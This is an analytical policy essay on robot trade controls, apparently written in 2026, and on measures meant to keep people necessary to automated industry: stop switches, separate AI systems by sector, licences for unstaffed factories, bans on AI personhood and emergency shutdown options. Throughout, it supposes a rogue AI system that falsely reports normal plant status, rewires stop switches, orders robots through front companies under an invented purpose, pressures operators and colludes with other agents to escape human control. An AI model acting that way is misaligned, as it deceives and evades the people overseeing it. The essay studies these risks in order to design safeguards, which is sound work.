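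The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes China's export rules as a restriction on humanoids. The announcement is less clear, because a note excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can be joined together into an export-controlled robot. Read literally, the note exempts most humanoids, so the rules cover mainly four-legged robots. The humanoid maker UBTECH said the rules would not directly affect its business, which fits that reading.

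Joints need a licence only if their makers designed them specially for the controlled robots and they exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A torque of 200 newton-metres can hold about 20 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm, and a joint that just meets both limits weighs two kilograms. Joints for exempt humanoids would also be exempt.

The rules on software and technology are much broader, because they cover items specially designed for any legged robot, including humanoids. The software includes operating systems, simulators and systems for training the robots' AI models. The rules also cover ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands, task planning and the coordination of many robots. An American company might therefore be able to buy a Chinese humanoid without a licence but not the know-how to make its hands. Motion-control technology for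 basic research is exempt.

The ministry justified the controls by saying that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that China may also want to exploit its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains. The rules came four months after the United States restricted foreign robots. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China was systematically controlling technologies in which its companies have a key role.

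### American restrictions on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC 2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The rule names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says lawyers and companies widely believe the target is China.

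The definition covers most ground robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a data connection and software for tasks such as navigation, including humanoids, four-legged robots and many robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed industrial arms, road vehicles and medical robots. Drones are listed separately.

A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that, unlike the drone rules, the list doesn't ban key components by themselves. The 65% test still puts pressure on companies that use Chinese parts.

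Morgan Stanley's researchers, cited by UA.News, estimated that a humanoid's actuators cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere in 2025. Suppose an American company combines the Chinese set with $28,000 of American parts. Only 56% of the cost is American, so the robot counts as foreign even if the company assembles it in Texas. If American actuators cost $58,000, switching to them would meet the test but raise the cost of components by 72%, from $50,000 to $86,000.

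The official reasons include dependence on foreign suppliers, spying and the danger that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes some of the evidence, including a case in which researchers took full control of several Unitree models over Bluetooth. The attack could spread from one robot to others nearby.

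The rule does little about such robots already on the market. Models authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, owners can keep using theirs, and makers can send certain software updates until at least January 2029. The rule doesn't restrict federal agencies either. Makers of new models can ask the Department of War for an exemption, and Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) reports that the department has been granting exemptions in batches since September.

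The FCC listed foreign networked power inverters on the same day, partly because a foreign company might be able to switch them off remotely. Solar-powered data centres need such devices, so the rule may also slow the construction of sites that could run without the grid.

In October, President Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. It covers far more equipment than the FCC rule but imposes no tariffs yet. Officials have 180 days, until about 26 April 2027, to report on talks with trading partners.

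### What trade controls can and cannot do

Trade controls can slow the growth of another country's robot fleet. If a country's supply of robots falls to a share s of what it was and then keeps doubling every T years, it needs

T × log₂(1/s)

years to get back to its earlier level. A country that loses three-quarters of its supply is set back two years if supply doubles every year, and one year if it doubles every six months. The delay would be longer if the missing parts were also holding back its own factories.

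Licences also reveal who is buying. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* explains that Chinese exporters of controlled goods have to document who will use them and for what. A single licence covers one shipment to one user. The new robot rules also require exporters of robots that come close to a threshold to declare the robots' exact specifications, and customs can hold the goods if it doubts the answers. An AI system that ordered controlled robots through a foreign front company would need a plausible user and purpose, which it could invent but someone might check.

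Chinese and American rules don't limit how many robots each country can have within its own borders. China makes nearly all of the world's humanoids, and buyers there need no export licence. If the rules reduce sales abroad, manufacturers may sell more robots in China at lower prices. In the United States, the number of American-made robots can grow as fast as factories can build them.

In the long run, the controls could make it easier for machines to become independent of people. The Department of War considers a company's commitment to manufacturing in the United States when deciding on exemptions, and Chinese licences give foreign customers a reason to develop their own joints and software. Both policies encourage countries to make whole robots from their own parts, which increases closure within each country. An AI system that controlled one country's industry would then need fewer imports,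 so foreign governments would be less able to stop it by cutting off supplies.

Governments designed these rules for national security, and the rules don't depend on whether people control the robots. A humanoid made in Ohio from American parts passes the FCC's test of origin even if an AI system directs it without human approval, but a new model made in Shenzhen fails unless the Department of War exempts it, even if a person has to approve every step.

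## Keeping people necessary to automated industry

A country could also regulate the independence of machines directly, by ensuring that the industries behind AI can't run for long without people. Cotra has suggested tracking how many people AI systems need, and several American states have passed laws on AI's legal status. Three further measures are possible: posts for people who can stop a plant, separate AI systems for power, chips and robots, and licences for factories without staff. These three designs are hypothetical and inferred from the weaknesses described earlier, not taken from published proposals, though RAND's researchers have suggested parts of them.

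### Counting the people AI systems need

In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says it matters a great deal for predicting threats whether AI systems need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. A government could decide in advance which rule would apply at each level. For example, it could require that people fill some posts once the number needed fell below 100,000.

The number would have to halve about 13 times to fall from ten million, the low end of Cotra's guess for today, to 1,000. Governments would have about 13 years if it halved every year, and under seven if it halved every six months. It might fall much less steadily, because one good general-purpose robot could take over many of the remaining jobs at once.

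Statistical agencies could count the necessary people, but they would have to work faster. According to Binder, the survey behind America's input-output tables runs only every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017. If the number of necessary people had halved every year since then, a count from 2017 would now be about 500 times too high. A yearly survey of a few hundred critical plants would be more useful than a complete survey published late.

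Inspectors could check companies' answers by sending part of the staff home and measuring how far output fell. A one-day test would miss monthly jobs, but a long test would give the machines practice at running alone. The results would also show which people an AI system would most need to bribe or threaten, so the agency should publish totals and keep the details secret.

### Posts that can stop a plant

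The law could require two people to be on duty at all times in every large power station, chip factory and robot factory, with a switch that cuts the main power through a circuit separate from the plant's computers. A stricter law could require the plant to shut down unless someone renewed its permission to run every 24 hours. The plant would then stop even if the operators were dead or locked out and couldn't use the switch. But a sick operator could cause a blackout, so a power station would need substitutes on call.

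A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays, and keeping two takes ten. At $100,000 each, the ten would cost $1 million a year. That is trivial for a chip factory that cost $20 billion, but it is a fifth of revenue for a workshop that sells $5 million of robots a year. Staffing 10,000 plants this way would cost $10 billion a year and employ 100,000 people.

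Wages may be the smaller part of the burden. People who watch a plant that almost never fails get bored and forget how to run it. A mistaken stop can ruin wafers worth more than years of their pay, so managers would discourage them from touching the switch. Companies in countries without such posts would avoid both the wages and these problems. Exempting small plants would help, and so would giving the operators useful maintenance work and having them run the plant by hand a few times a year. These drills would reduce output, but they would preserve the skills people would need to take over.

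A more basic problem is that robots skilled enough to maintain a plant could also rewire its switch. A law can require a person's approval without making the person physically necessary, and an AI system acting against its owners' wishes would have no reason to obey the law. The switch would be safer some distance away, at a substation or gas valve on a site closed to robots. Inspectors could test it by pulling it without warning. A remote switch would not work for a plant with its own solar panels and batteries, which would need a switch on site and people to guard it.

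### Workers who only follow instructions

An operator who sees only what an AI system displays has little more control than the workers in Cotra's earpiece example. If the system's goal were to keep the plant running, it could falsely report that everything was normal.

More operators would not solve this problem if they all had the same information. Suppose that each of three operators has a 50% chance of noticing a harmful order. If they have separate sources of information, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same false reading, the chance may be no higher than 50%. Operators therefore need some instruments that the AI system can't alter, and a way to contact people outside the plant.

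People who are supposed to stop an automated system also need protection from being dismissed by it. California's SB 947 comes close to providing this. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bill would prohibit employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the basis of an automated decision. If an employer relied mainly on such a decision, a person would have to corroborate it. By mid-September, the legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed or vetoed it. The person who corroborates dismissals could also end up approving them without checking them properly, especially with hundreds of cases a day.

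Inspectors could measure whether operators exercise real control by sending them harmless but wrong orders. If the operators carried out 18 out of 20, they would be supplying labor but exercising little control. Even obedient workers would keep some power, because a strike can succeed while replacements are scarce, but they would have to learn that something was wrong before they could use it.

### Separate AI systems for power, chips and robots

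An AI system that controlled power stations, chip factories and robot factories would have most of what it needed to maintain itself. A law could bar any one system from running all three. Competition law offers a partial model, since the European Union already limits how far one company can both generate electricity and run the transmission grid.

Suppose the system in each sector has a 5% chance of joining an attempt to escape human control. If the three systems were independent, the chance that all three would join would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they were copies of the same model, the chance could be close to 5%, because whatever went wrong in training would affect every copy.

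The law would therefore need to define "one system" by the model's weights and developer as well as by the company using it. Otherwise three companies could run the same model under different names. A regulator could compare digital fingerprints of the weights, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, so the regulator would also need the developers' records. Some companies would have to use a worse model than their competitors, and they would lobby for exemptions.

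Different models could still cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated despite being isolated. A power company's AI system also has legitimate reasons to communicate with a chip factory's, for instance about when to reduce demand. Separation would make a joint plan harder to form and easier to notice, but it probably wouldn't stop very capable systems from forming one.

### Licences for factories without people

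A licensing law would require companies to get permission before running an unstaffed factory that makes robots, chips or power equipment. A weaker law would only require them to report the hours the factory ran unattended and what it made. RAND discusses a possible ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials, but an unattended factory that makes ordinary repair robots might do more to make AI systems independent of people.

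A fleet of 100,000 robots that last five years needs 20,000 replacements a year. If licences allowed factories to make only 5,000 robots a year without people, people would have to help make the other 15,000. But if the people disappeared, the machines could still sustain a fleet of 25,000, so the cap would limit the size of a self-sustaining fleet but would not prevent one. An owner might also avoid needing a licence by keeping a few people at a factory that could run without them, so inspectors would have to test whether the factory could run alone as well as check how it normally ran.

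Labour inspectors could easily spot a factory that drew full power all night with nobody inside by comparing its payroll and door records with its electricity bills. Companies could divide production among many small factories to stay below the threshold, so regulators would have to add up the output of factories with the same owner or the same AI system.

Vermeer and colleagues cite America's aviation agencies and financial regulators as imperfect models for institutions to oversee robots. Licensing factories would be easier than inspecting millions of robots.

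### Property, company office and legal personality

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Under current American law, companies are legal persons but AI systems are not. If an AI system directs a power station, a person or company still owns the station and has the legal right to take back control.

Some states have written this position into law. The commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and also covered animals and environmental entities. Tennessee's excludes AI, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from its definition of "person". It became law on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy). Among their reasons for the bill, its sponsors cited companies that had appointed AI chief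 executives (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A planned Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no rights. They mainly prevent judges from recognising such rights later. AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether AI agents may run a company. An agent running a company could direct its factories without owning anything itself.

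The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would close much of this gap. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company and void any such appointment. Luna's job running the San Francisco shop would probably count as a manager's role under the bill. AI systems also could not own land, bank accounts or digital assets, and anything they earned would belong to the person responsible for their development, deployment or operation. Owners would have to supervise systems that could affect public safety. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives has a similar ban on company roles.

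The Ohio bill would still leave several ways around it:

- Three different companies might develop, deploy and operate the same system, and the bill doesn't settle which of them would own its earnings.
- A stolen copy on hacked computers might have no responsible operator to supervise it.
- A human director could sign whatever the AI system recommended. Company registries can check that a director exists, but not that the director makes the decisions.
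- A forum post, *ohio house bill 469*, raises the case of a company from another state that allows AI officers. American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough.

Some scholars oppose a complete ban. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, as described in AI Frontiers, argue that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts. A system with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from using computers. It could also pay people to maintain its hardware, which would give it less reason to take what it needed by force.

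An AI system could use the same property to buy robots and a power station. AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights might help a rogue system gather wealth, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might not need them. It prefers narrow bans, for example on access to bank accounts or the stock market. Banning AI systems from owning or directing power stations, chip factories and robot factories would target physical independence more precisely, and would still allow experiments with small contracts.

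These laws may also be hard to revise. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises five state bills for having no expiry date and no process for scientific review. Requiring a review every few years would address that criticism without giving AI systems any rights now.

### Disconnecting machines in an emergency

If prevention failed, governments would have to disconnect robots, computers or power supplies quickly. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework combines containing and neutralising the system with preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it.

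In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four exercises that RAND ran to explore such a crisis. Current and former officials and researchers played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

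In every exercise the players wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but they judged the government's ability to do this to be poor. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first, and many of the companies they would need help from were foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an attacker might control the software. Others worried about security and civil rights if the government could switch off so many products. All the players wanted a plan written before the crisis.

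The right response also depended on who had attacked. The players wanted to prepare for war if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was AI agents, and they considered these responses incompatible. Each exercise lasted two hours and involved no real equipment, so the exercises are better evidence of what officials don't know than of which switches would work.

Officials may also struggle to decide when an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in AI companies' safety frameworks. It warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. A threshold for physical independence could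 be the discovery that an AI system had secretly arranged its own power supply or robot repairs.

Waiting until a rogue AI system had spread around the world would leave only bad options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three and concludes that none is likely to be reliable. They are shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses. The pulses could reach up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken them tenfold, and data centres might be well shielded. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack. If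 the AI system had shielded robots, the pulses could hurt people more than machines.

He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which look more practical while people still control the supply. Crews would also have to stop the backup generators, which start when the grid is disconnected. Cutting power to charging stations would stop many robots within hours. Engineers would have to build and test separate circuits and manual backups in advance to avoid cutting off hospitals and water pumps as well.

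### Whether some country would always say yes

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep the technology from every other country, and the temptation to use it would never go away, so he expects that someone would eventually give in.

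The military stakes strengthen this objection. Binder calculates that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in such a race, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would match the rest of the world combined in about 19 months.

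Even a mild rule could become expensive at that speed. Suppose that a rule lengthens the doubling time from one year by a fraction x. After t years, output as a share of what it would have been is

2^(t/(1+x) − t)

If x were 1%, a country would be 7% poorer after ten years than without the rule. If x were 5%, it would be 28% poorer, and its government would be under great pressure to drop the rule.

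But Binder's argument is mainly about stopping automation, while these measures would allow nearly all of it. Keeping a few operators at each large plant might add much less than 1% to the doubling time. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep the operators, because no ruler benefits from an industry that can ignore the ruler's orders. For now, a country that allowed full automation would need chips and equipment from other countries, which could make human operators a condition of sale. They would lose that leverage if the country learned to make everything itself. So Binder is probably right about a permanent ban on full automation, but less clearly right about safeguards that barely slow growth and that the leading industrial countries adopt early.

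### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

Binder also worries about how full automation would affect politics. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, and he thinks this need has helped make them accountable to their citizens. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people. If machines supplied the income and the army, every government could do the same. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors make a related argument about a slow loss of human influence, which they call "gradual disempowerment".

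Reserving some jobs for people would do little to solve this problem. The 100,000 operators in the earlier example are about 0.03% of the American population. Only they could stop the factories, and a government might choose them for their loyalty. Keeping a few specialists necessary could protect people against a rogue AI system without giving ordinary citizens more influence over their government.

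One reply is that political rights don't depend only on work. Pensioners vote, and governments try to win their support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. Binder himself says that none of this is inevitable, and that within a decade or so of full automation, machines could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American.

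These examples are only partly reassuring. Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and pensioners have children who work. Citizens of a fully automated country could own shares in its factories or vote on whether to license them, but a government that wanted to take those rights away would need fewer people to help it.
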